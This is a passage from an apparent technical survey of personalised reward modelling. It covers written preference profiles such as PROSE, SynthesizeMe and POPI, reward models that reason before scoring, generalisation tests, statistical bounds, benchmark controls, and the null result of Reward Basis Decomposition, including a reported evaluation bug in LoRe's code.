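| VRF (Lee and colleagues) | 1 to 9 on PRISM | One pass through the encoder, 0.6 ms | Yes, for the profile and for each prediction |
| Comparisons in the input (Wang and colleagues) | 4 | No fitting, but the model processes the comparisons again when scoring | No |
| Choices with response times (Sun and colleagues) | 4 to 16 | No fitting | No |
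| P-TTT (Wang and colleagues) | 4 | One pass over the comparisons; 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast overall as comparisons in the input | No |
| AMPLe (Oh and colleagues) | Up to 20 to 40 with four attributes | Fresh sampling of possible profiles for each question | Yes, a probability for every profile |

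## Inferring the profile as a written description

A language model can write the preference profile in words instead of computing it as numbers. It infers the user's preferences from their choices or from texts they have written, and describes them. Another model then uses this description to score responses to a new prompt. The scorer may be a reward model trained to use such text, or an ordinary language model, called a judge, instructed to pick the response this user would like better.

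A written profile can list several preferences and the conditions under which each applies. The phrase "short answers to coding questions, long answers to history questions" completely describes the coding-and-history user without requiring reward features that separate the two topics. The judge also serves as the selector, since it can determine from the prompt which half of the phrase applies. The user can read and correct the profile, and a developer can pass it to a different model, whereas a list of user weights cannot be interpreted without its reward features.

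Text is much worse at recording strength and uncertainty. After five short coding answers, the logistic regression in the previous section gave a brevity weight of 1.18 with a standard deviation of 0.73. The phrase "prefers short answers" does not specify how short, how much detail the user would give up or how good the evidence is, so the judge has to fill these in using its general assumptions about people. Irrelevant details of presentation also affect performance, including the order of the preferences, which makes no difference in a weighted sum. In *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) found that sorting the inferred preferences by length lowered performance by 11% on average.

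### PROSE: a checked list of preferences from writing samples

PROSE, the method in that paper, learns from texts the user has written. When the user supplies a new text, PROSE retrieves up to three earlier texts on similar tasks, along with the preferences it inferred from them, and merges those preferences into one description. It then follows this description to attempt the new task itself.

Next, a language model compares this attempt with the user's own text and edits the description to reduce the difference. PROSE then writes a new attempt from the edited description and repeats the comparison, for up to five rounds. It stops early if the two texts match or the description no longer changes. Writing from the description can reveal errors that rereading would miss, because a description can sound right and still produce the wrong text.

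PROSE then splits the descriptions from all the rounds into single preferences, such as "use emojis", and checks each one against the retrieved texts. A language model rates every text from −2 (strongly contradicts the preference) to 2 (strongly confirms it). PROSE deletes any preference whose average rating falls below a threshold, which Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues set between 0.25 and 0.75 depending on the language model.

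The researchers tested PROSE on PLUME, their benchmark of nine simulated users who write emails or summarise articles. GPT-4o plays the users, each of whom has four preferences. They chose preferences that don't overlap, contradict each other or match what a language model does by default. One user wants summaries with a question-and-answer structure, personification, archaic language and the style of a podcast.

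Over successive rounds, PROSE's description of this user came to cover more of the user's four preferences, but it also gained one that is not among them. After one round, the description mentioned archaic language and a poetic, narrative style. The podcast format appeared in the second round and personified metaphors in the fourth. The description never included the question-and-answer structure, only frequent rhetorical questions. By the fifth round, it also included a preference for titles that evoke "transformation and mystery", which presumably came from the subject of one article.

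GPT-4o rated how clearly each new text showed each of the four true preferences, from −2 to 2. The main comparison was with CIPHER, an earlier method that infers a description in a single step. CIPHER originally learned from users' edits to a draft, but here it received the same writing samples as PROSE. The averages below cover four language models, with five samples per user.

| What the writing model received | Average score |
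|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | −1.00 |
| CIPHER's description | 0.14 |
| PROSE's description | 1.07 |
| Past samples in the prompt | 1.37 |
| Past samples and PROSE's description | 1.49 |
| The true preferences | 1.83 |

PROSE's scores rose with the number of samples, and more reliably than CIPHER's. About two thirds of its lead over CIPHER came from better-worded instructions, since a one-step version with PROSE's instructions scored 0.74. The check against other texts added only 0.05. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues explain that the items it deleted, such as "include personal details about characters", rarely contradicted the true preferences, so leaving them in lowered the score little.

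PROSE's descriptions were also hardly more faithful than CIPHER's. On a scale from 0 to 4, GPT-4o rated their similarity to the user's true preferences at 1.49, compared with 1.46 for the better version of CIPHER. A description can evidently lead to much better texts without being much closer to those preferences.

PLUME tests preferences that all apply at the same time. In PRELUDE, the benchmark it replaces, each user's preferences varied by topic, and the system had to work out which applied. PLUME instead treats each topic as a separate, known user, so a user's preferences do not switch.

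PROSE's check could handle switching, but only if the model proposes the condition. Suppose PROSE retrieves two coding texts and one history text from someone who writes briefly about code and at length about history. The preference "write briefly" gets ratings of 2, 2 and −2, an average of 0.67. At a threshold of 0.5, PROSE keeps the preference and wrongly applies it to history, while at 0.75 PROSE deletes the preference even though it is right for coding. "Write briefly about code" would get 2, 2 and 0, an average of 1.33, and pass either threshold.

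### Guessing the reasons behind a choice

A comparison reveals less than a writing sample, because it records what the user chose but not why. *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks what to eat tonight and prefers "Pizza!" to "Go eat steak". The user may want a vegetarian option, or may like the enthusiasm or the brevity.

One method uses abductive reasoning, which means inferring an explanation for an observed outcome. A language model reads a prompt and two responses, then writes two personas, which are one-sentence descriptions of a user. One describes a user who would prefer the chosen response, and the other describes a user who would prefer the rejected one. To check a persona, GPT-4o reads it and picks the response that user would prefer. For personas written by the largest model tested, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion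 parameters, GPT-4o picked the intended response 91% of the time. Accuracy was only about six percentage points lower for personas that explained the rejected response.

This result is useful for creating training data. Balepur and colleagues added the personas to three datasets, covering advice, dialogue and vocabulary memory aids, and trained an eight-billion-parameter model to write responses that suit a given persona. The baseline was the same model trained on the same comparisons without personas and given a persona only when responding. On average, a judge found the persona-trained model's responses better tailored in 45.8% of cases and worse in 26.7%, with the rest tied. Eight students also wrote 144 personas of their own and rated the persona-trained model's responses as clearly better tailored on advice questions and slightly better on dialogue.

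An explanation that fits one choice, however, is weak evidence of the user's real reason, because the language model can explain the opposite choice almost as convincingly. Telling the explanations apart requires the user's other choices.

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses a user's other choices. A language model guesses which response the user chose in each comparison and writes down its reasoning, and SynthesizeMe discards the reasoning behind wrong guesses. It repeats this ten times with random subsets of the user's comparisons and keeps the reasoning that best helps predict a separate set of the same user's choices. It writes a persona from this reasoning, then runs a similar search with the persona included to select the most informative past comparisons. The judge receives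 the persona and the selected comparisons.

Ryan and colleagues tested this on PersonalRewardBench, which they built from 723 PRISM participants and 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous language models. They kept only users with at least five comparisons, and only comparisons on which five automatic judges disagreed strongly. With a 70-billion-parameter judge, accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose from 56.7% without a profile to 62.0%. A judge that kept a running list of facts about the user reached 57.6%. On PRISM, accuracy rose less, from 54.4% to 57.0%.

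A population-only reward model, trained on thousands of comparisons from the same two sources, did much better than any of these judges, scoring 71.5% on Chatbot Arena and 63.5% on PRISM. Adding SynthesizeMe's personas to its training raised these scores by less than a point, well within the margin of error. On this benchmark, learning what the datasets' users generally choose helped more than describing each user to an untrained judge.

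### Training the summariser by how useful its summaries are

PROSE and SynthesizeMe rely on a language model's existing ability to describe people. *POPI* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead trains the model that writes the description. This model reads a user's signals, such as four past comparisons, and writes eight candidate summaries. Each summary's reward depends on how well it helps a second, frozen language model tell the user's chosen response from the rejected one. Reinforcement learning then makes the more useful summaries more likely.

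Let a(y) be the change in the log-probability that the frozen model gives to response y when it reads the summary. The penalty for a summary is

−ln σ( β [a(y⁺) − a(y⁻)] ),

which is the Bradley–Terry penalty with βa(y) as the reward. Take β = 0.1. A summary that calls for child-friendly language might raise the log-probability of a simple explanation, which the user chose, by 8 and lower that of a technical one by 2. The penalty is then −ln σ(1) = 0.31. A summary like "the user values clear, helpful answers" might raise both by 5, which gives a penalty of 0.69, the same as no summary at all. Training therefore discourages statements that could apply to anyone.

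Chen and colleagues tested POPI on simulated users, and GPT-4o judged whether personalised responses suited the user better than unpersonalised ones. The figures below are win rates when a frozen three-billion-parameter model wrote the responses.

| Dataset | Past comparisons in the prompt | Untrained summary | POPI's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELIX: explanations for five levels of education | 49.3% | 47.4% | 63.8% |
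| Review: media reviews that differ in sentiment and length | 53.5% | 57.7% | 81.0% |
| Roleplay: dialogue with detailed fictional users | 35.3% | 39.4% | 55.4% |

On ELIX, POPI's summaries averaged 53 tokens (word fragments), compared with 536 for the untrained summaries and 3,175 for the comparisons themselves. Shortening the untrained summaries to 79 tokens left their win rate at 47.5%, so POPI's advantage came from the content of its summaries. The gain on Roleplay was small, probably because eight comparisons on scattered topics gave little information about users with elaborate personas.

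POPI writes one summary per user and assumes that preferences stay stable from prompt to prompt. A variant that also read the new prompt before summarising won 66.4% of the time on ELIX, compared with 63.8% without it, a difference within the margin of error. Chen and colleagues take this as support for their assumption, but ELIX is a poor test of it because each user wants explanations at a single level of education, so reading the prompt could help little. A user who is an expert in chemistry and a beginner in history would need a summary that depends on the prompt or lists both levels.

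Optimising text for one model can also make it a poor description. Chen and colleagues alternated between training the summariser and training the responding model, using models of one billion parameters. The summaries grew from 223 tokens to 2,048. The original, frozen model had a win rate of only 17.0% with these summaries, compared with 52.5% with summaries from the ordinary procedure.

### Reward models that reason before scoring

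*P-GenRM*, by Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), writes a new profile for every prompt. From a few of the user's past comparisons, the reward model infers a persona for the current situation, turns it into a list of weighted criteria and scores each response against them. The model is first trained on worked evaluations by OpenAI's o3 model, filtered to remove unsuitable examples. It then goes through reinforcement learning, where it receives a reward of 1 for scoring the chosen response higher and up to 0.5 more for reasoning that covers the user's stated preferences. The last stage of training adds progressively harder cases.

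Zhang and colleagues show the criteria for one user in two situations.

| Criterion | Recommending music | Discussing moral responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 30 | 30 |
| Factual accuracy | 20 | 25 |
| Fluency and clarity | 15 | 20 |
| Creativity | 10 | – |
| Variety of ideas | 10 | – |
| Philosophical engagement | – | 15 |
| Values | 10 | 5 |
| Safety | 5 | 5 |

The criteria change with the situation, but their weights should be treated with some caution. Readable reasoning makes errors in the weights visible but doesn't prevent them. For the moral question, the user's weight on values "jumps to 30" for ethical topics, according to the written analysis, but the criteria give values a weight of 5.

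On PersonalRewardBench, the eight-billion-parameter P-GenRM was right 72.7% of the time on Chatbot Arena and 65.3% on PRISM. A population-only reward model of the same size reached 67.2% and 63.3%, and combining that model with SynthesizeMe gave 69.8% and 62.8%. Averaging 16 separately generated evaluations for the user and adding eight based on similar users raised P-GenRM to 75.9% and 68.1%. Evaluations based only on similar users scored 66.9% and 57.7%, so the user's own choices mattered.

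P-GenRM needs at least three comparisons to be worth using. With one or two, it was less accurate than the population-only model on Chatbot Arena. Its accuracy there was 59.8% with one comparison, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four.

*PersRM-R1* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to writing style. Its reward model takes one or a few texts by a person, analyses their style and scores how closely each of two responses matches it. Most people have written too little to train on, so a pipeline creates the comparisons. The better response is another text by the same author, or a copy of the author's text with up to six words replaced by synonyms. The worse one is by a different author, is off topic or is a language model's imitation of the author. A larger model writes the reasoning for each comparison, and the pipeline keeps it only if it favours the better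 response. The reward model is trained on these examples first, and then with reinforcement learning.

The data come from 50 news writers and 21 people who wrote in several genres, such as emails, essays and blogs. Li and colleagues report that PersRM-R1 was more accurate than reward models of similar size and matched much larger ones, including on genres absent from training. None of the test writers appeared in the training data, but the standard test included only five writers and the test of new genres only three. PersRM-R1 also learns to recognise a writer's style, and people may not always want responses that sound like themselves. Li and colleagues also assume that personal traits stay the same across genres, which would be wrong for someone who writes terse emails and expansive essays.

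### Whether writing the profile down helps

Several of these papers compared giving the model a written profile with giving it the user's past examples directly, and their results conflict.

| Test | Neither | Past examples | Written profile | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, GPT-4o, score from −2 to 2 | −0.97 | 1.32 | 1.35 | 1.57 |
| The same test, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters | −1.05 | 1.42 | 0.67 | 1.38 |
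| Ryan and colleagues, 70-billion-parameter judge, Chatbot Arena | 56.7% | 62.0% | 53.7% | 62.0% |
| The same test, 8-billion-parameter judge | 53.7% | 55.1% | 57.4% | 57.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues, untrained 70-billion-parameter judge, Chatbot Arena | 57.0% | 58.7% | – | 65.6% |
| Chen and colleagues, frozen model, ELIX, win rate | 50% | 49.3% | 63.8% | – |
| The same method, trained model, comparisons from the AlignX forum dataset | 50% | 56.0% | 52.5% | – |

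A description that a model writes from a user's examples cannot contain more information about that user than the examples do. It can make the information easier to use, but it may also leave some out. Whether it helps depends on how well the writing model selects what to include and how well the responding model can use the raw examples. On ELIX, the frozen three-billion-parameter model did not benefit from 3,175 tokens of comparisons, so a good summary helped a great deal. On AlignX, the responding model had been trained to read the comparisons directly, and its performance fell by 3.5 points when a summary replaced them. Summaries can still help a trained model, however. On ELIX, a model trained on POPI's summaries won 64.0% of the time, compared with 56.1% for one trained on the raw comparisons.

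SynthesizeMe's results are the clearest evidence against relying on the description alone. With the 70-billion-parameter judge, the persona alone did no better than having no profile, and the selected comparisons accounted for the whole gain. The pattern was different with the smaller judge, but the margins of error on Chatbot Arena are about four points either way, so most of these differences are uncertain. Written profiles also lost far more accuracy than EpiPersona's codebook entries in unfamiliar conversations.

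Small models seem to write poor descriptions unless they are trained to do it. In the PROSE experiment, the seven-billion-parameter model's own descriptions raised its score only about 70% as much as past samples did, and adding them to the samples didn't help. With GPT-4o, descriptions and samples raised the score about equally. *WikiPersonas* (Tang, Akyürek and colleagues, 2025) simulated the preferences of 50 famous people and compared each inferred persona with a reference that GPT-4 had written knowing the person's name. Personas by Zephyr, another seven-billion-parameter model, scored 0.23 for word overlap with the right person's reference and 0.22 with a random person's. GPT-4's personas scored 0.29 and 0.26.

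Tang and colleagues still conclude that explicit inference is worthwhile. They put inferred preferences before the prompt and trained one shared model on everyone's data in this form. This personalised the model's responses effectively, especially on topics where people's preferences clash. Word overlap is a crude measure. It misses paraphrases, and even the references for two different people scored 0.33 against each other, so the small model's personas may contain more than the overlap suggests. Without training, these personas improved the model's predictions only slightly.

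Stronger models may make written profiles more useful relative to examples. PROSE's scores improved more with the quality of the language model than those of competing methods, and with GPT-4o its descriptions slightly outperformed past samples while using about a tenth of the tokens. SynthesizeMe's results are less clear. It raised accuracy in 12 of 14 further combinations of model and dataset, but lowered it on Chatbot Arena for both Gemini 2.5 models, the strongest judges there. A developer who can accommodate the longer input has good reason to supply both the description and the examples, since the combination was at or near the top in every test.

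### How a plausible description can be false

Suppose a language model reads five comparisons in which the coding-and-history user picked the shorter coding answer. It might write, "The user is a busy professional who values efficiency and prefers concise answers." This description fits all five choices, but so do "prefers short answers to coding questions" and "dislikes comments in code". The model invented the job, and the user does not prefer concise answers in general. A judge that reads the description will favour short history answers, and the mention of a busy professional strengthens that bias.

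The five comparisons can't expose the mistake. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that inferring a persona from a single example can't reveal, for instance, that someone wants short answers about news and long ones about food. More examples help only if they vary in the relevant way. The best check is to use the description to predict choices that the model did not see when writing it, including some from other contexts. Here, a few history questions would be enough to expose the mistake, whereas another five coding questions would make the false description seem even better supported.

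The check also needs enough unseen choices, particularly if the system tries several descriptions and keeps the best. If a system tries ten descriptions that are no better than guessing, the chance that at least one predicts all three unseen choices correctly is 1 − (7/8)¹⁰, or 74%. The chance falls to 27% with five unseen choices and 1% with ten. SynthesizeMe keeps the best of ten attempts, and its users often supply only 5 to 15 comparisons in total.

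A description can also predict well because it is true of nearly everyone. PRISM participants had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from a language model, and Ryan and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini whether each persona matched its owner's statement. With the 70-billion-parameter model, 56.1% of personas matched. When they paired statements with randomly chosen users' personas, about 47% still matched. To catch a generic description, a developer can have the judge predict the same choices using another user's profile. If accuracy hardly falls, the description contains little specific to this user.

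## Testing whether a profile predicts the user's new choices

Held-out accuracy measures how well a preference profile predicts choices that weren't used to build it. Held-out comparisons can differ from the fitted ones in several ways, and a profile can pass an easy test but fail a harder one.

### Four levels of generalisation

The easiest test uses new prompts from users whose data helped train the model. Barreto and colleagues call this intra-user generalisation. Inter-user generalisation, where the users are new and the model has to infer their profiles from a few comparisons, is usually harder. On simulated users, Lee and colleagues found PReF 13 points less accurate for new users than for known ones.

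A test can also put a user in a new situation, for example by building the profile from coding questions and testing it on history questions. Or the test user may combine preferences found in the training data in a new way. For instance, every training user might want answers that are either brief and formal or chatty and casual, while the test user wants brief, casual answers.

The level matters because an average can hide a failure. A profile built only from the coding-and-history user's coding choices fails on every history question, but still scores 67% on a test that mixes the two topics in the usual proportions. EpiPersona showed a milder failure on real data, losing 4.3 points on conversations unlike a user's earlier ones.

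### More users or more comparisons per user

A developer with a fixed budget can question many people briefly or a few people at length. Barreto and colleagues derive a bound that helps with this choice. Suppose m raters each supply n comparisons. Let L_S be a fixed model's average loss on these data and L_D its average loss over the whole population, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ,

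|L_D − L_S| ≤ (1/3m) [ g + √( g² + 18gm (W/n + B) ) ], where g = ln(2/δ).

W is the average variance of the loss within one rater's comparisons, and B is the variance of the average loss between raters. Increasing the number of comparisons per rater, n, reduces W/n but does not change B, so the bound cannot reach zero with a fixed number of raters. Increasing the number of raters, m, reduces the whole expression roughly in proportion to 1/√m.

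With W = 0.04, B = 0.01 and 95% confidence, the bound is 0.047 for 100 raters who make ten comparisons each. Unlimited comparisons from the same 100 people lower it only to 0.042, because those people may be an unrepresentative sample however well the developer knows them. Collecting one comparison from each of 1,000 people, for the same total of 1,000, gives 0.020.

By this bound, one comparison per rater is the best use of a fixed budget. This design works well for estimating a model's average loss, including on test sets, but it is less helpful for learning personal weights because a single choice gives very little information about one person.

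Personalisation can also improve accuracy only when users disagree about which response is better. Let z be the probability that a given user prefers response A to response B. The best guess made without knowing the user is right with probability max(E[z], 1 − E[z]), where E is the average over users. The best guess made knowing the user's z is right with probability E[max(z, 1 − z)]. If half of all users choose A 90% of the time and the other half choose it 10% of the time, these probabilities are 50% and 90%. If everybody chooses A 70% of the time, both are 70%, so the extra user weights can't improve the best possible accuracy, and fitting them takes more data.

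Barreto and colleagues tested these ideas on simulated users so that they could control how much the users disagreed. Each user either likes or dislikes each of 13 measurable properties of a response, such as its length or its number of adverbs, so there are 8,192 possible users. A model with two billion parameters learned its own reward features from the raters' choices, without access to the 13 properties. They then tested the model on 500 new users. When likes and dislikes are equally common, this mainly tests new combinations, because almost every individual like and dislike will have appeared among the raters.

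Accuracy rose with the number of raters. With at least 32 features, accuracy hardly fell as users became more varied, while the population-only model got much worse. After ten comparisons from each new user, the personalised model predicted about 70% of choices correctly. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the same ten comparisons in their prompts, did no better than chance, though both are now old models.

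As one baseline, the researchers trained a population-only model, then refitted its last layer to each new user's ten comparisons. The refitted model did no better than the original. Features learned without distinguishing between raters seem to lose much of the information about how raters differ.

In a further experiment, Barreto and colleagues used existing reward models as simulated users, holding out each in turn as the new user. The personalised model matched or beat the baselines in most cases. However, they had kept only the comparisons on which at least three simulated users disagreed with the majority. The result therefore shows that the method can exploit disagreement, but not how much disagreement ordinary data contains.

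### How varied the users have to be

Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, studies how varied users must be for shared reward features to work efficiently. Kang assumes a fixed group of users, each with one set of weights, and measures regret, the reward lost when the system's top-ranked response is not the user's real favourite. If the users are varied enough, total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs, and the number of comparisons needed to reduce expected regret to ε grows only as ln(1/ε). Kang reports that without that variety, regret over T rounds grows at least in proportion to ln T for a broad class of learning methods.

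A simple way to check for enough variety is to compute the matrix

G = E[λ_u λ_uᵀ],

the average over users of each weight vector multiplied by its own transpose. If G is invertible, the users' weights cover every direction. Give each user one brevity weight for coding and one for history. If half of the users are (3, 3) and half are (−3, −3), every entry of G is 9 and its determinant is zero, because nobody's choices separate the two topics. If half are (3, 3) and half are (3, −3), G has 9s on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so it is invertible. Kang's exact condition is weaker, since it counts only the directions that could change somebody's best response.

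The claim that user diversity is sufficient is better supported than the claim that it is necessary. Kang also assumes a closed and bounded set of possible models, and a minimum gap between each user's best and second-best responses. Under these assumptions, two models that give everyone nearly the same scores already recommend the same responses. The diversity condition then seems always to hold, so the lower bound would cover no cases. Kang's theorem for data collected in advance has no diversity condition. The simulations all used diverse users, and regret levelled off early as predicted, but no run used uniform users for comparison.

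The matrix is still a useful check for a developer whose new users' tastes may vary in ways the training users' tastes did not.

### What each benchmark can show

Most of the successes in earlier sections come from simulated users, and the simulations differ in how complicated they make each person. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025) built one of the most widely used simulations, *PersonalLLM*. They collected 10,402 open-ended prompts with eight good responses to each, and scored every response with ten existing reward models. Each simulated user is a random set of non-negative weights on those ten scores. On about half of the prompts, a majority of these users had the same favourite response. That share was close to 90% when users were instead simulated by telling a reward model to judge as people with various written personas would, so weighting reward models produces much more disagreement.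 Zollo and colleagues do not claim that their users closely resemble real people.

| Benchmark | What determines one user's choices | What a good result can show |
|---|---|---|
| UF-P-2 and UF-P-4 | One quality, such as honesty | The model can work out which of two or four types a user is |
| Attributes (Shenfeld and colleagues) | Two traits | The model can add two preferences together |
| PersonalLLM (Zollo and colleagues) | A non-negative mixture of ten reward models | The model can recover a blend of widely shared tastes |
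| Simulated raters (Barreto and colleagues) | Thirteen likes and dislikes of equal strength | The model can handle new combinations of known preferences |
| Simulated personas (Eldagla and colleagues) | A few liked and a few disliked concepts out of ten | The model can separate users who want opposite things |
| PRISM and Community Alignment | Unknown | The profile improves predictions of real choices, though not whether it describes the user correctly |

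None of these simulated users switches tastes between contexts, so a method can score well on every simulated benchmark in the table without representing several tastes in one person.

### Controls that a claim of personalisation needs

A personalised model may beat a standard reward model because it had more training or better data. The fairest comparison is with a population-only model, which is identical except that it lacks the user-specific part.

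The test with another user's profile, described in the previous section, also works for numerical profiles. Suppose accuracy is 62% with the user's own profile, 61% with a randomly chosen user's and 57% with none. Only one point of the five-point gain depends on whose profile it is. The other four come from information that would help predict almost any user's choices.

If a user's own profile and another user's profile predict the user's choices equally well, users may have no distinct preferences that matter for these choices, or the method may be unable to find them. To help tell which, the developer can simulate users with known preferences, or add known preferences to real data, and check whether the method recovers them from a realistic number of comparisons.

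The developer also has to keep all comparisons from the test prompts out of the training data. If several comparisons involve the same responses, a random split can put some in training and others in the test, and the model can score well by memorizing which response usually wins. Testing whether the profile predicts choices in new situations requires a stricter split that holds out whole topics.

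Eldagla and colleagues had all their simulated users judge the same responses. If each user had judged responses written for them, a population-only model could have done well just by detecting the tailored response.

Even with every control in place, a few comparisons give only a rough estimate of the model's accuracy for one user. If a user has n independent held-out comparisons and the model's true accuracy is p, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.6 and n = 15, that is √(0.24/15) = 0.126, or about 13 percentage points. A measured accuracy of 60% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 35% to 85%.

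Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 60% for each of 1,000 users. With 15 comparisons each, about 90 users would appear to have an accuracy of 80% or more, and about 210 would appear to have one below 50%. A developer looking for the users who benefit most from personalisation would find many who appear to, but these differences would be due to chance. Reducing the standard error for one user to two percentage points would take 600 comparisons. The average over all 1,000 users would still be precise, with a standard error of about 0.4 points, because it uses 15,000 comparisons.

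### Reward Basis Decomposition

Eldagla and colleagues designed their method, Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD), to make the comparison with a population-only model easy. It splits each user's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal deviation:

r_u(x, y) = (w̄ + δ_u) · φ(x, y).

The shared weights w̄ describe what the population prefers, and δ_u describes how user u differs. As in LoRe, the reward features φ are linear functions of an existing reward model's frozen embedding. Training fits φ, w̄ and every δ_u together, with one penalty on the size of the shared part and another on the size of the deviations. Setting every δ_u to zero leaves a population-only model.

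The first test used 60 simulated personas whose true preferences were known. They judged 14,400 pairs drawn from a shared pool of 1,200 responses. At least two personas made opposite choices on 37% of the distinct pairs. On one split of the data, held-out accuracy was 91% with each persona's own fitted weights and 52% with a single set of weights for everyone. The personas' true preferences predicted every choice. Averaged over four runs, a persona's own weights were 40 percentage points more accurate than another persona's.

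RBD made good predictions but could not reliably tell the personas apart. In a separate test, it matched only about half of them more closely to their own planted preferences than to any other persona's.

The result was very different with real people. Eldagla and colleagues took 200 users from Community Alignment who had at least 50 comparisons each and a median of 225. RBD was about three points more accurate than the original reward model, but the whole gain came from the shared weights. The personal deviations changed accuracy by −0.07 points, with a standard deviation of 0.19 across runs and numbers of features.

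The penalty on the deviations might have been suppressing real differences, so the researchers tried nine penalty strengths, including zero. The personal part was not useful at any of them, or when they restricted the test to the 141 users with at least 200 comparisons or the 37 with at least 250.

They then fitted the shared part on 140 users and adapted only the deviation for each of the other 60. The original reward model was 63.8% accurate for these new users. The last column gives the mean difference and its standard deviation over three runs.

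| Comparisons per new user | Shared weights only | After adaptation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

The loss after five comparisons is no larger than the variation between runs, so it is only weak evidence that adaptation does harm. Still, adaptation did not help at any of the four sizes.

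In PRISM, which has less data per person, a user's own weights again predicted that user's choices no better than another user's weights did. The test used 1,029 users and 15,754 held-out comparisons, with a median of 15 per user.

To check whether PRISM has too little data, Eldagla and colleagues planted a preference in its real embeddings. They split users into two groups with opposite tastes along one direction and altered the embeddings so that this taste affected the choices. With 15 comparisons per user, overall test accuracy rose from 54% to about 83%. Personal weights reached 88%, compared with 57% for a single set of weights, so 15 comparisons are enough to find a preference of this kind and strength.

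### The formatting error in LoRe's code

While preparing RBD's comparison with LoRe, Eldagla and colleagues found the error that had inflated LoRe's published accuracies. The released code stored each chosen response as plain text but each rejected response as a list, so the rejected response reached the language model inside square brackets, with added quotation marks and commas. LoRe could therefore identify the chosen response from the punctuation alone.

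Correcting the format lowered held-out accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, roughly the accuracy of the original reward model. The published result had seemed to show almost perfect knowledge of people's tastes. Bose and colleagues confirmed in private correspondence that the formatting problem caused the difference.

Holding out data could not reveal this error, because the same punctuation marked the answers in both the training and test sets. A better check is to randomly swap the chosen and rejected responses before formatting them. The labels are then random, so accuracy should fall to 50%, but with this error it would have stayed near 98%.

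The 98% figure was also suspiciously high for real choices. In the repeat test with ten people described earlier, the participants' own inconsistency implied a ceiling of about 80%, though other people and tasks may be more predictable.

Eldagla and colleagues corrected a second fault, in which the code treated a column from an internal layer of the language model as the original model's reward direction. Both faults were in the code rather than in LoRe's design. Even with the code corrected, however, LoRe largely memorised its training comparisons from Community Alignment. It was 99.5% accurate on those but only 61% accurate on held-out ones, about three points below the original reward model.

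### How far the null result reaches

Eldagla and colleagues limit their conclusion to what RBD can recover with this embedding, kind of model and data, and do not conclude that people lack individual preferences. Within those limits the result is strong, because it held across two datasets, several numbers of features and a wide range of penalties. An average gain of even one point on Community Alignment would probably have been noticeable.

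The embedding is the most likely place for individual preferences to get lost. It comes from a frozen reward model trained to predict what people in general prefer. Barreto and colleagues refitted the last layer of a similar baseline without success. RBD's tests with known answers can't rule this problem out, because the planted preferences were directions in the embedding. If the embedding barely represented dry humour, for example, RBD could not detect a user's preference for it.

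The preference planted in PRISM was also strong. Even at the weaker of the two strengths reported, it was half as large as a typical difference between two responses' embeddings. If those differences were spread evenly over the embedding's 4,096 dimensions, the difference along a typical direction would be only 1/64 of the total length, and the planted preference would be about 32 times as large as that. Real preferences are presumably weaker.

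RBD gives each user one fixed set of weights, so a preference that varies by context can also look like no preference. If the features don't separate coding from history, RBD would detect no length preference in a user who asks about both equally often but prefers short answers for one and long answers for the other.

### A positive result with images

In *Personalize at Test Time*, Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026) report that personal weights clearly improved predictions of people's real choices between generated images. They used 631 people with long histories in the Pick-a-Pic dataset and held out 50 comparisons from each. An evaluator scores every image on 50 visual dimensions, which the researchers derived from about 500 attributes such as art style and mood. Each user's reward is a weighted sum of these scores, and each weight combines a shared part and a personal deviation, as in RBD.

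The experiment includes a population-only baseline, which gives every user the same weights. Users were grouped by their number of training comparisons, and in all four groups personal weights beat the baseline by 5.5 to 7.9 percentage points of accuracy. Among the 120 users with 31 to 60 training comparisons, accuracy was 77.1% with personal weights and 69.3% without. There were more than 31,000 test comparisons in total, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

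This method may suit images better than text. A person can take in two pictures at a glance and react to colour or style, while a choice between two written answers also depends on whether they are correct. The visual dimensions may also preserve more of what users disagree about than the embedding of a general reward model does. The amount of data is a less likely explanation, because RBD had a median of 225 comparisons per user on Community Alignment and still found nothing.

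Personal taste may not explain all of the gain. Chen and colleagues found that people who judged the same Pick-a-Pic pair agreed 94% of the time, which leaves little room for differences in taste, at least on those pairs. Personal weights could instead reflect what each user asks for. Someone who mostly requests portraits would get weights that suit portraits, which would improve predictions even if everyone agreed on what makes a good portrait.

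Bai and colleagues do not describe splitting the data by prompt or testing with another user's weights. Testing the portrait lover's weights on the same person's choices among landscapes would show whether the weights reflect the person's taste or only the subject of portraits. It would also be useful to test how well the weights of another user who requests portraits predict this person's choices.

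### Where personalisation pays, and what it can cost

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on three datasets and found that the benefit of personalisation depended heavily on how much the users disagreed. Two of the datasets are simulated. In P-SOUPS, each user has one of two opposite preferences on each of expertise, informativeness and style. The third contains the five most active annotators' real choices between summaries of Reddit posts. The last column compares a general reward model with the personalised ones.

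| Dataset | Comparisons with any disagreement | How often the majority matches a given user | Gain from personalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS, simulated | 100% | 51% to 59% | Largest |
| PersonalLLM, simulated | 87% | 33% to 93% | Substantial |
| Reddit summaries, human | 49% | 81% to 87% | Little |

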